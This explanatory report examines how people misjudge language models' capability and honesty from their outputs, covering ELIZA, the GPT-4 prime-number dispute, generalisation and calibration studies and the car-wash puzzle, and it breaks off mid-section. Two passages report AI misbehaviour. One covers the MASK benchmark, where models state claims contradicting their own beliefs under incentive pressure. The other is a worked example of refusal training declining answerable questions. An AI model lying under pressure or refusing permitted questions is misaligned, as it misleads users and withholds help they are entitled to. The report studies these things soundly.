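# How users form misleading impressions of language model capabilities and honesty from their outputs

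## What can a conversation show about the model behind it?

Most people encounter large language models, which are computer programs that produce text, through chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. After a few exchanges, they form a view of the model. They may decide that it is brilliant at law, or that its makers have forbidden it to give its real opinion. Such impressions guide what people do next. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, an article for general readers, explains that someone who overrates a chatbot may rely on it for legal or mental-health advice, while someone who underrates it may refuse a medical triage tool that would have sped up their care.

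Whether the impressions are right depends partly on psychology and partly on how the text comes to be on the screen.

### From training to the text on the screen

Users rarely have reason to separate the *model* from the *assistant*. The model is the trained network, a very large set of numbers (its weights) that turn text into probabilities for what comes next. The assistant is the product that a company builds on the model by adding standing instructions, tools such as web search, filters and a chat window. These additions can make a large difference to performance. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, cites a test of factual questions in which adding search results to the prompt improved the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 by 32.6% to 49.0%. If someone used GPT-4 without search and found it weak on facts, part of the weakness they saw came from the lack of a search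 tool.

Developers train a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, they run an enormous body of text through the network and adjust its weights so that it better predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers then train it on examples of instructions with good responses. They also use *learning from human feedback*, in which people rate or compare responses and training adjusts the weights to make the kind they prefer more likely. *Refusal training* teaches the model to decline certain requests.

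These later stages of training change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so Lin argues against picturing them as a mask over a neutral core. A product can also have removable filters. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Some of its refusals on political topics come from the weights, but in the official app, separate filters on the company's servers also interrupt or overwrite replies. A person who asks the app about Taiwan and gets no answer cannot tell whether the weights or the filters were responsible.

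Chance also affects the answer a user sees. The model supplies probabilities for the next token, and software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs, and a user who asks once sees only one of them. Answers can vary even with the randomness turned off. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this remaining variation to server load. The number of requests a server handles together affects the order in which its chips add numbers, which affects the rounding and occasionally changes which token ranks highest. In the company's test, one model received the same request 1,000 times with the randomness setting at zero and gave 80 different replies, which were identical for the first 102 tokens.

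### Capability, accuracy, honesty and safety

*Capability* means what a model can do under some suitable prompt and set-up, and *behaviour* means what it actually outputs in a given situation. Repeated success is stronger evidence about capability than a single failure. If a model repeatedly writes working programs of a certain kind, it can write them. If it fails once, the failure shows only that it did not write a working program with that prompt, in that product, on that run, and it may or may not have the capability.

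*Accuracy* means that a statement matches the world, and a *hallucination* is a false statement presented as fact. *Honesty* means that a statement matches what the model itself represents as true, so a model can be honest and wrong, or dishonest and right by luck. *Safety* is the extent to which a model or assistant avoids doing harm, or helping people do it, across all the situations in which people use it, and one polite conversation covers very few of those situations.

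Honesty is the hardest of these to observe because it requires evidence of what a model "represents as true". In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked a model a checkable question several times in neutral terms and treated a consistent answer as its belief. They also gave it a prompt with an incentive to say something else, such as a request for a press statement that the truth would undermine. If the statement contradicted the belief, they counted it as a lie, even if the statement was true. Across 27 models, training computation correlated positively with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). The scores come from models of early 2025 and are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that a model can be more accurate without being more honest, so correct answers are no sign that a model would stick to them under pressure.

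Writers disagree about whether to say that language models "lie". Willison (2023), in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, granted that the models have no intentions or opinions but defended the word anyway. He thought new users needed a blunt warning that ChatGPT makes things up, and that "hallucinate" or "confabulate" would only lead to a digression about linguistics. An article in The Conversation rejects the word, drawing on the "assurance" theory from the philosophy of testimony. On this theory, a person who tells a friend that it is raining takes responsibility for its being so, and a liar exploits the trust which that guarantee invites. The article concludes that ChatGPT can give false statements but cannot lie, because it cannot take responsibility for anything, and that people can at most *rely* on it, as they rely on an automatic sprinkler.

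Both sides have a point, but they are mostly arguing about different faults. Willison's favourite example is ChatGPT inventing the contents of a web page from its address, which is a failure of accuracy. Calling that a lie suggests that the program had the right answer and held it back. The philosophical argument settles who deserves blame, but not whether a model's statements contradict the answers it gives when asked neutrally. Ren and colleagues could measure such contradictions without a theory of moral agency. Their definition of lying does require an intent to make someone believe the falsehood, and they wrote that intent into the scenarios instead of checking for it in the model. A sceptic may therefore still dislike the label, but the contradiction exists whatever it is called. From here on, this report uses "lie" only in this narrow sense.

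### Cues that work on people

People reasonably judge one another by fluency, confidence and candour. Someone who talks easily about tax law has usually spent time on it. Someone who sounds certain risks embarrassment, and listeners give weight to an awkward admission because the speaker has something to lose by making it. A language model can show all three qualities without the study or the personal risk. Pretraining lets it write fluently on subjects it has almost no information about, and training on human feedback reinforces whatever manner the raters liked. Lin notes that even the familiar assistant voice owes much to product settings, such as long, cautious standing instructions.

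The cues can still be useful, since a model's wording may track its accuracy to some degree. Researchers have measured the "calibration gap", the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. Users also pay attention to content. In-Mind describes an experiment in which people made numerical estimates with advice from ChatGPT. They gave the advice more weight when it came with an explanation, and less when the explanation hinted that the advice was poor. But moving automatically from cue to conclusion is unreliable, because people learned to do it from dealing with humans.

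People were already judging a program's abilities from its conversation in the 1960s. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT developed ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations, between 1964 and 1966 (IEEE Spectrum, *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*). As *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains, the program scanned a sentence for a keyword, split the sentence using a template and reassembled the pieces with a stock phrase. Given "It seems that you hate me", it kept the words between "you" and "me" and printed "What makes you think I hate you". Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, and the knowledge and reasoning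 they saw in the program were, in Weizenbaum's phrase, "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

Weizenbaum hoped that explaining how ELIZA worked would dispel the illusion that it understood its users, and Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, held that a user would not defend that illusion "against all odds". But in a history of the program, Korducki reports that users went on crediting it with understanding and empathy even after they had heard how rudimentary it was. ELIZA did not lead to the study of such users that might have followed. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that Weizenbaum meant the program as a platform for research into human–machine conversation, and that this purpose was obscured when it accidentally became famous as a chatbot.

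ELIZA shows that people can feel understood by a program that understands nothing, so the feeling alone is weak evidence that a program understands them. It doesn't show that the feeling is always false, because today's models do far more processing to produce a reply than ELIZA did.

### When an output counts as evidence

That reasoning generalises. An output is evidence for a belief only if it is likelier when the belief is true than when it is false. How strong the evidence is depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, by a rule of probability known as Bayes' theorem:

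odds after seeing the output = odds before × (chance of the output if the belief is true ÷ chance of the output if it is false)

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, however striking the output. An example with invented numbers shows how easily a ratio can fall close to 1. Suppose a model knows the answers to 90% of the questions in some field, meaning that it would give them under a suitable prompt. Its refusal training makes it decline half of the questions it could answer and 60% of those it could not. Out of 1,000 questions:

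| | Model has the answer | Model lacks the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 450 | 60 | 510 |
| Responds | 450 | 40 | 490 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Suppose a model lacks the answers to 10% of a set of questions, and refuses 60% of those and 50% of the rest. Out of 1,000 questions, it would refuse 510, and it would lack the answer to 60 of those. A refusal therefore raises the chance that the model lacks the answer only from 10% to about 12%. A user who gets a refusal has learned almost nothing about the model's knowledge, although the refusal may have made them think it can't answer.

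If we change one invented number so that the model declines only 5% of the questions it could answer, it refuses 45 questions it could answer and 60 it couldn't. The same refusal now raises the chance of ignorance from 10% to 57%. The user can't tell from the refusal which of these two models they are using. They would need to know how often the model declines things it can do, and a single chat doesn't show that. Asking again may not help much either, because if one rule about the topic produced both refusals, the second adds hardly any information.

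### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

By the summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users believed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to prove them right. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. One task was to think step by step and say whether a number was prime. In the first version of the paper, dated 18 July, GPT-4's accuracy on 500 questions fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, some news outlets ran headlines asking whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, and others announced that it was.

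Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime. On such a set, a program that always prints "yes" scores 100% and one that always prints "no" scores zero, though neither does any arithmetic. They then tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, each the product of two primes greater than 30. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of these prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction. On these numbers, a "yes" from the March GPT-4 was about as likely for a composite as for a prime. The ratio was close to 1, so the 97.6% score had never been good evidence that GPT-4 had a skill it could later lose.

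Chen and colleagues revised the paper within weeks and added 500 composite numbers of their own to the test. GPT-4's accuracy still fell between March and June, but by less, from 84.0% to 51.1%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. (A table in the revised paper instead gives 49.6% for GPT-4 in June and 56.8% for GPT-3.5 in March.) Both June figures for GPT-4 are close to the 50% a model would score by giving the same answer every time on an evenly split set, and the June version did call almost every number composite.

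The 84% is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's judgment that all four versions were "equally awful", because always giving the same answer would score only 50% on an even split of primes and composites. The most likely explanation is the choice of composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 95% of the composites in that range have a factor below 30. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed those to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. So the March GPT-4 could probably identify easy composites and defaulted to "prime" on the hard ones. Its written reasoning is consistent with this. For 16450, it wrote that the number is even and stopped. For 19997, it listed the primes to try and stated that none of them divides the number, but showed no division.

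GPT-4 may not have lost even this modest skill by June, but it had certainly stopped writing out its steps. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to about four, a bare yes or no, although the prompt still asked for step-by-step thinking. In March, that request had raised the score by 24.4 percentage points. Without it, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 50.5%. Most of the measured fall therefore coincided with this change in behaviour. To show a lost capability, someone would have had to search seriously for a prompt that made the June version show its working, and then find that it still failed. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor said they had found no evidence of capability degradation, and that slightly different prompts were needed to bring the capability out. The first claim follows from the data, and the second is plausible, but their July reply had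 not reported a prompt that worked for primes.

The episode is long out of date as a guide to what AI can do in mathematics, since specialised systems reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025. The complaints users made in 2023 may also have had a real basis. Narayanan and Kapoor granted that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a lost capability. People had spent weeks finding prompts that then stopped working, and software built on the old behaviour could break.

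## How do people guess what a model can do from a few answers?

The people who decided in 2023 that ChatGPT was getting dumber were generalizing from what they had heard about its answers to one kind of question. Anyone who uses a general-purpose model has to generalize in a similar way, because nobody can try every task in advance. A business owner who likes an assistant's summaries of meeting notes must guess whether it would also answer clients' emails well.

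### Beliefs before and after an answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, gave this guessing a mathematical form. Take a model f and a question x that a person has not yet put to it. The person has a *prior belief*, b(x | f), which is the probability they give to the model answering x correctly. They then see how the model answers some other question, x′, and arrive at a *posterior belief*, b(x | x′, f). The change in belief is the difference between the two:

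Δ(x | x′, f) = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

The *human generalization function* describes how a person who sees a model's answer to one question updates their belief about whether it will answer another correctly. For example, someone might think a model has a 60% chance of correctly answering a question about metabolism, then lower that to 40% after seeing it get a chemistry question wrong. The change in their belief, Δ, is −20 percentage points.

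Vafa and his co-authors ran an online survey to find out what the rule looks like. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw its answer to another question, and then estimated again. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections and ranged from law and literature to logic puzzles. In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, most pairs did not change participants' beliefs. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change beliefs, and used mostly those. The resulting 18,972 examples deliberately over-represent cases in which people generalise.

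People's generalisations were also fairly predictable. On new pairs of questions, BERT distinguished those that changed people's beliefs from those that didn't with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A predictor that used only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. BERT's predictions also suggest that people react more to errors. Over 10,000 random pairs, the average predicted chance of a belief change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For instance, a wrong answer to a simple question about colours would damage people's confidence in a model's chemistry, while a right one would do little to raise it.

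### How a better model can do worse in use

A conventional test fixes the questions in advance. If p(x) is the share of the test that question x makes up, and t(x, f(x)) is 1 when the model's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score is the sum of p(x) × t(x, f(x)) over all the questions. In use, people choose the questions, and their choice depends on what they believe about the model. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace p(x) with h(x | f), the share of questions that people hand over to this particular model:

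performance in use = Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

A model affects the results people get through both the answers it gives and the questions people trust it with. In one example, two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model A can do nothing else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, a gap that would be very odd in a person. B is at least as good as A on every question. But a user who correctly sees that A can only do arithmetic asks it only arithmetic questions, and gets 100% right answers. A user who concludes that B can do all of mathematics asks it all three kinds of question. With 100 questions of each kind, B gets 200 out of 300 right, or 67%.

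B's user is worse off than A's only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. B gave 100 more right answers than A, but also 100 wrong ones. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one subtracts c, A's user gains 100 and B's user gains 200 − 100c, which is less than 100 only if c is greater than 1. The problem therefore matters most where mistakes are most harmful.

Participants who saw Meta's Llama-2 correctly work out an economic quantity became more confident that it would get a basic arithmetic question right, but it got that question wrong. The researchers compared eight models by using BERT to estimate people's beliefs and scoring how well those estimates matched each model's answers. For a user willing to give a model a question when 50% confident it will answer correctly, GPT-4 scored best (0.569) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored worst (0.466). For a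 user who requires 99% confidence, Alpaca scored best (0.392) and GPT-4 scored worst (0.379). The paper concludes that larger models can give people false confidence.

That conclusion is stronger than the numbers support. The gap at the 99% level is 0.013, from 500 sampled pairs of questions. At that level, the scoring formula weights a wrong answer 99 times as much as a right one, then divides by the total weight. The score is therefore very nearly the average doubt people had about the questions the model got wrong, and making fewer errors barely improves it. The result means that people would have been slightly less suspicious of GPT-4's errors than of Alpaca's, probably because GPT-4 had more often got the first question right. It doesn't show that GPT-4 would cause more harm in high-stakes work, where the number of errors also matters. All eight models are now out of date, but the argument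 about h(x | f) applies to any model whose strengths don't follow the human pattern.

### Judging a machine by human difficulty

The calculus example works because, among people, someone who has mastered the advanced material can nearly always do the basics. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, studied what happens when people carry this expectation over to AI, a habit they call *human projection*. In their account, a person assumes that an agent has a single level of ability in a subject and that every task has a level of difficulty. Success on a hard task is then strong evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy task is strong evidence of low ability. The scoring of many school tests rests on the same assumptions. With AI, the trouble is in the difficulty scale:

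perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

The number λ runs from 0 to 1. At 1, the person judges the machine exactly as they would judge a pupil.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured human difficulty as the share of adults who got a problem wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% of the problems right, and its accuracy had no detectable relationship to human difficulty. It failed about one in five of both the easy and the hard problems.

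The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results and another 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen person. On average, people gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of answering correctly, which was almost exactly right. But they expected about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. For each extra percentage point of difficulty for humans, predictions fell by about 0.32 points for ChatGPT and 0.67 for a person. People estimated ChatGPT's overall error rate well but misjudged which problems it would get wrong, which they need to know when deciding what to give it.

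Participants also saw one of the agent's results and revised a prediction about another problem. As the theory predicts, a success raised expectations of ChatGPT more when the problem was hard, and a failure lowered them more when it was easy. The problem's difficulty mattered about twice as much after a success as after a failure.

In a further experiment, participants assigned 60 problems one by one to a human or an AI and saw the outcome each time. Humans solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school problems, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants then made a final choice covering ten problems of each kind, and the best choice was to use the AI only for the high-school problems. When the researchers presented the AI as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them, 34% of participants chose it for all the problems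 and 55% made the best choice. When they presented it as a "black box", 15% chose it for all the problems and 73% made the best choice.

These last two groups had only 59 and 58 people. In an earlier sample of 309, fewer people also handed everything to the black box, but they were no more likely to make the best choice. That improved only after the researchers told participants which problems were at grade-school level and which were at high-school level. Giving the AI all 20 problems was also only a small mistake, since it yields 13.2 right answers on average, compared with 14.4 for the best split and 10.1 for giving them all to humans.

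Dreyfuss and Raux found a more harmful reaction among parents using Dewey, a chatbot on the pregnancy and child-rearing website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a stock of prepared answers that people have checked, so its mistakes are usually sound answers to a different question. The researchers picked pairs of real conversations in which two users asked the same thing and got equally useless answers, but one misunderstanding was much more natural than the other. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a more natural mistake than advice on baby food.

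Every participant was a parent, expecting a child or hoping to have one, and saw a chatbot give three good answers followed by two failures. The failures were natural misunderstandings for 451 people and strange ones for 454. People's estimates of the chatbot's accuracy fell 80% more after the strange failures than after the natural ones, and their trust fell 75% more. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a library of parenting articles, 49% of those who had seen natural misunderstandings chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used it.

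Both groups judged the same chatbot, so their judgments differed because of which errors they happened to see. But the harsher group may not have been mistaken. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that a strange error is weak evidence against Dewey, because its matching software measures similarity differently than a person does, and they note that most of its answers are useful. However, their experiment does not test whether chatbots that make stranger errors also make more of them. A parent who doesn't know how Dewey works could reasonably suspect that they do.

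### What a correct definition shows

A teacher who asks a student to define a haiku relies on the fact that people misunderstand things in only a few, orderly ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will both define it and write it wrongly. A correct definition is therefore strong evidence that a person understands. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that it is weaker evidence that a language model does.

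"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats an interpretation of a concept as a rule that sorts examples into valid and invalid. One rule is correct, and people hold only a limited set of incorrect ones. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions that nobody with one of those incorrect rules would get entirely right, so a person who passes must have the correct rule. But if a model can have an incorrect rule that no person would have, it can pass the keystone without understanding the concept. The paper calls this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages of Russian legend. In its opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, fails to write lines that follow it, and then correctly judges that its own words don't rhyme.

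The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time both at producing an example under set conditions and at editing one. For judging whether a given example fitted the concept, the paper reports a scaled error rate of 0.55, where 1 means guessing. Guessing gets half of such questions wrong, so the models were wrong about 28% of the time.

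Some models also contradicted themselves. The researchers had each model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted its first answer about 32% of the time, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, did so less than 2% of the time. In another test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them and graded the answers. About 31% of the grades differed from those a model with a consistent grasp of the concept would have given. The researchers treat this figure (0.62 on their scale) as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve its own wrong answers. This assumes that every inconsistency is a failure to understand the concept, but some may be calculation errors.

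The weakest part of the argument is the comparison with people. It depends on people who can define a concept being good at applying it, but Mancoridis and colleagues gave no group of people the same tasks. Instead, they give examples of errors that they judge nobody who understood the concept would make. This is convincing for rhyme but less so for game theory, where students often learn a definition before they can use it. The researchers acknowledge that one correct definition may be too weak a test, and they tried a stricter one that also required several correct applications. Models that passed it were only modestly more likely to succeed on further tasks. The researchers have good evidence that a correct definition was a poor guide to correct use in models from 2024 and early 2025, but how much poorer a guide it was than in people remains unmeasured.

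### Where human judgement of difficulty works

People's sense of what is hard sometimes holds for models too. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) had specialists turn recent physics, biology and chemistry papers into 405 questions, each describing an experiment and asking for its outcome. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 14% and 26% without web search. Human experts scored about 20% on questions in their own subfields.

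The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. Their own accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy also rose with the experts' feasibility ratings and fell as the experts' difficulty ratings increased, but it showed no consistent relation to the models' own ratings. A researcher deciding which of a model's predictions to take seriously would therefore have done better to use the experts' ratings than the model's.

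In school mathematics, by contrast, how hard people found a problem did not predict whether ChatGPT would get it wrong. A likely reason for the difference is that the experts were rating whether a question could be answered from the information given. If the description of an experiment doesn't settle its outcome, neither a person nor a machine can work it out reliably. A school problem contains everything needed to solve it, so who fails depends on the solver's weaknesses, which differ between people and models. The experts also knew their fields and judged each question directly. Their success is a reason to trust specialists about which questions have findable answers, but not a reason to trust a user who generalises from a few replies in a chat.

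Researchers have only theories about why the weaknesses differ. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, trace them to training data. They argue that text records what people concluded but seldom the thinking behind it, such as noticing that a plan is failing and changing course. Models are therefore strong where data and tests are plentiful and unreliable elsewhere. In their example, leading models of late 2025 wrote hundreds of lines of working code for a web app for practising chess endgames, but often filled it with impossible positions. A novice programmer might have struggled with the code but would have checked the positions. The paper also proposes training models on data about human thought and brain activity, a remedy that remains largely untried.

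### Counting letters and washing cars

Failures of this sort are entertaining, and some become popular tests of whether AI is any good. One of the best known is counting the r's in "strawberry". Dreyfuss and Raux note that ChatGPT failed this test despite having passed an exam from an MBA course. The usual explanation is that a model receives text as tokens, so its input doesn't directly contain the separate letters. A model can get round this by spelling the word out before it counts. The failure is therefore mostly evidence about how text reaches the model, and a poor guide to how the model would handle a legal argument.

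The favourite test question of 2026 was whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They have to drive, because the car must be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question spread on social media in February, with a post in which four chat assistants all recommended walking. In a follow-up test of 53 models, only five were right every time.

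To find the cause, they took seven models whose weights are public and measured how strongly each one favoured "walk" over "drive" at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The preference for walking faded with distance along much the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop, whereas a model that treated the car's presence as a requirement would favour driving at every distance. The need to bring the car moved the whole curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount, which was too small to outweigh the preference for walking at short distances. Six of the seven models switched to "drive" only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh was right at every distance, but only because it had little preference for walking even when the trip was for a coffee 10 metres away.

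A correct answer can therefore be misleading too. A model that has simply learned to favour driving gets the car-wash question right, and would also tell someone to drive there to buy a gift card. To separate the two cases, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios. In one version of each pair, a hidden requirement rules out the tempting option. In the other, a small edit removes the requirement, for instance by turning a couch into a lamp. A model's *selectivity* is how often it chooses the demanding option when the requirement applies, minus how often it does so when it doesn't. These are the results for some of the ten models, with human raters for comparison:

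| | Chose the demanding option when needed | Chose it when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The human figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only scenarios on which the raters largely agreed. Even so, these models did not generally lack common sense of this kind. They seldom missed a hidden requirement and more often acted on one that wasn't there. The viral question happened to involve the kind of requirement they handled worst, where an object had to be present at the destination. In a separate test of 14 models, accuracy was 61.5% for this kind and between 82% and 93% for others.

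A wrong answer also doesn't show that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times with no other instructions, and it was wrong every time. When instructed to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering, it was right 85% of the time. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that with the same instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100, each time noting that the car had to be there. But when the instruction was placed inside two longer prompts of the kind that companies put in their products, the score fell to 0% in one and 30% in the other. So a user could see a model fail in one product when it would have passed in another. Only two of the six correct answers behind the 30% score mentioned the need for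 the car, so some of the six may have been right for the wrong reason.

Models from mid-2026 still often failed harder versions of the puzzle. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built 1,145 questions around impossible plans, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and added numbers that suggest a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 avoided it in 45.5%, and eight of the 12 models were below 30%. The researchers kept the questions that a strong model failed and rewrote the ones it answered correctly, so these figures are not everyday failure rates and are not presented as such.

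Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to apply it, because the models could often state the relevant fact without the surrounding task. But they followed up only on cases in which the model had already noticed the problem and gone along with the plan anyway, so it could be expected to have the knowledge. Their conclusion is less secure for cases in which the model never mentioned the problem, which made up 31% of cases for Claude Opus 4.7.

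A person who proposed walking to the car wash would seem badly confused, because hardly anyone makes that mistake. But 48 of the 53 models in the February test made it at least some of the time. When nearly every model fails a question, a failure barely helps tell a good model from a bad one. The failure is more useful as a warning that a model may give bad practical advice when a short distance or a low price favors one option and an unstated requirement favors another. A user who knows this can mention the requirement.

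### How soon a verdict goes out of date

Even a fair judgement of what models can't do may soon be out of date. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared earlier forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated that progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

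Todd's forecasts were among the bolder ones. In August 2025, he expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem.

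Mathematics was an extreme case. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. Weaknesses in subjects where answers are harder to check may also last longer, if Mineault and colleagues are right about what causes them. They still warned that their chess example might no longer work by the time anyone read about it.

Part of Todd's explanation for the errors also applies to people who test models themselves. Progress on a benchmark often comes as repeated doublings, so a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who tries five problems has a 90% chance of seeing the model fail all of them if it solves 2% of such problems, an 82% chance if it solves 4%, and a 33% chance if it solves 20%. The model will therefore seem hopeless to that person through several doublings and then suddenly competent.

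## Why do long and confident answers seem more correct?

Testing a model on five problems only works for someone who can check the answers. People who ask a chat assistant about something unfamiliar have to judge its reply by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this by comparing their judgements with a signal inside the model that users don't normally see.

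### Comparing people's confidence with the model's

That signal is the probability the model assigns to its answer. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the model's next token and scaled them to add up to 1. For trivia questions, they had the model write a short answer, then asked it whether that answer was true or false and used the probability of "true".

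One study tested GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on 350 exam-style questions each, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on 336 trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

The paper gives a made-up example. A model assigns option C a probability of 0.46, more than any other option, so it answers C. A second prompt tells the model that its answer is C and asks for an explanation. Someone reads the explanation and puts the chance that C is right at 95%, but the right answer is A. The reader never saw that the model had given C less than an even chance. The explanation also couldn't help the reader much in judging the answer, because the prompt asked the model to defend C whether or not C was right.

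The researchers scored the real judgements in two ways. *Calibration error* is how far confidence is from accuracy. They sorted the N judgements into bands by confidence and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right. They then averaged the differences, weighting each band m by the number of judgements in it, n(m):

calibration error = Σ (n(m) ÷ N) × |average confidence in band m − share right in band m|

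If people's confidence in the answers in one band averages 90% and 60% of those answers are right, the difference for that band is 0.30. *Discrimination* is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting.

The calibration gap and the discrimination gap are the differences between people's scores and the model's. For GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.104 for the model and 0.264 for people, a gap of 0.160. Discrimination was 0.751 for the model and 0.589 for people, a gap of 0.162. These discrimination scores mean that, given one right and one wrong answer, the model's confidence would be higher for the right one about 75 times in 100, and people's about 59 times.

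The calibration figures probably overstate how much people overtrust the model in everyday use. The researchers spread their questions across all levels of model confidence, so hard questions are over-represented. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a larger trivia sample right, but only 63% of the questions people saw. Someone who correctly believed that the model is usually good at trivia would therefore count as overconfident. The discrimination scores avoid this problem because they depend only on which answers people trusted more.

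### Length and wording

In a second experiment, with 179 new participants, the researchers told the model to write in its explanations that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. They also used three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The third version gave only the answer and the level of confidence, in about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

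People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in the bare statements. The extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the statistical test favoured no real difference. The researchers suggest that people were reading shallowly and treating length as a sign of quality, as readers of academic peer reviews also do. The experiment shows that length raised people's confidence even when it carried no information. It doesn't show that length is always uninformative, because the researchers set the length themselves.

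Participants responded more sensibly to the wording. They were most confident when the model wrote that it was sure and least confident when it wrote that it was not. So the researchers asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's own confidence. For GPT-3.5, they used "not sure" for answers with a probability up to 0.65, "somewhat sure" for those above 0.65 and up to 0.75, and "sure" for the rest. Under that rule, the reader in the made-up case would have read that the model was not sure about C.

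Both gaps narrowed for all three models:

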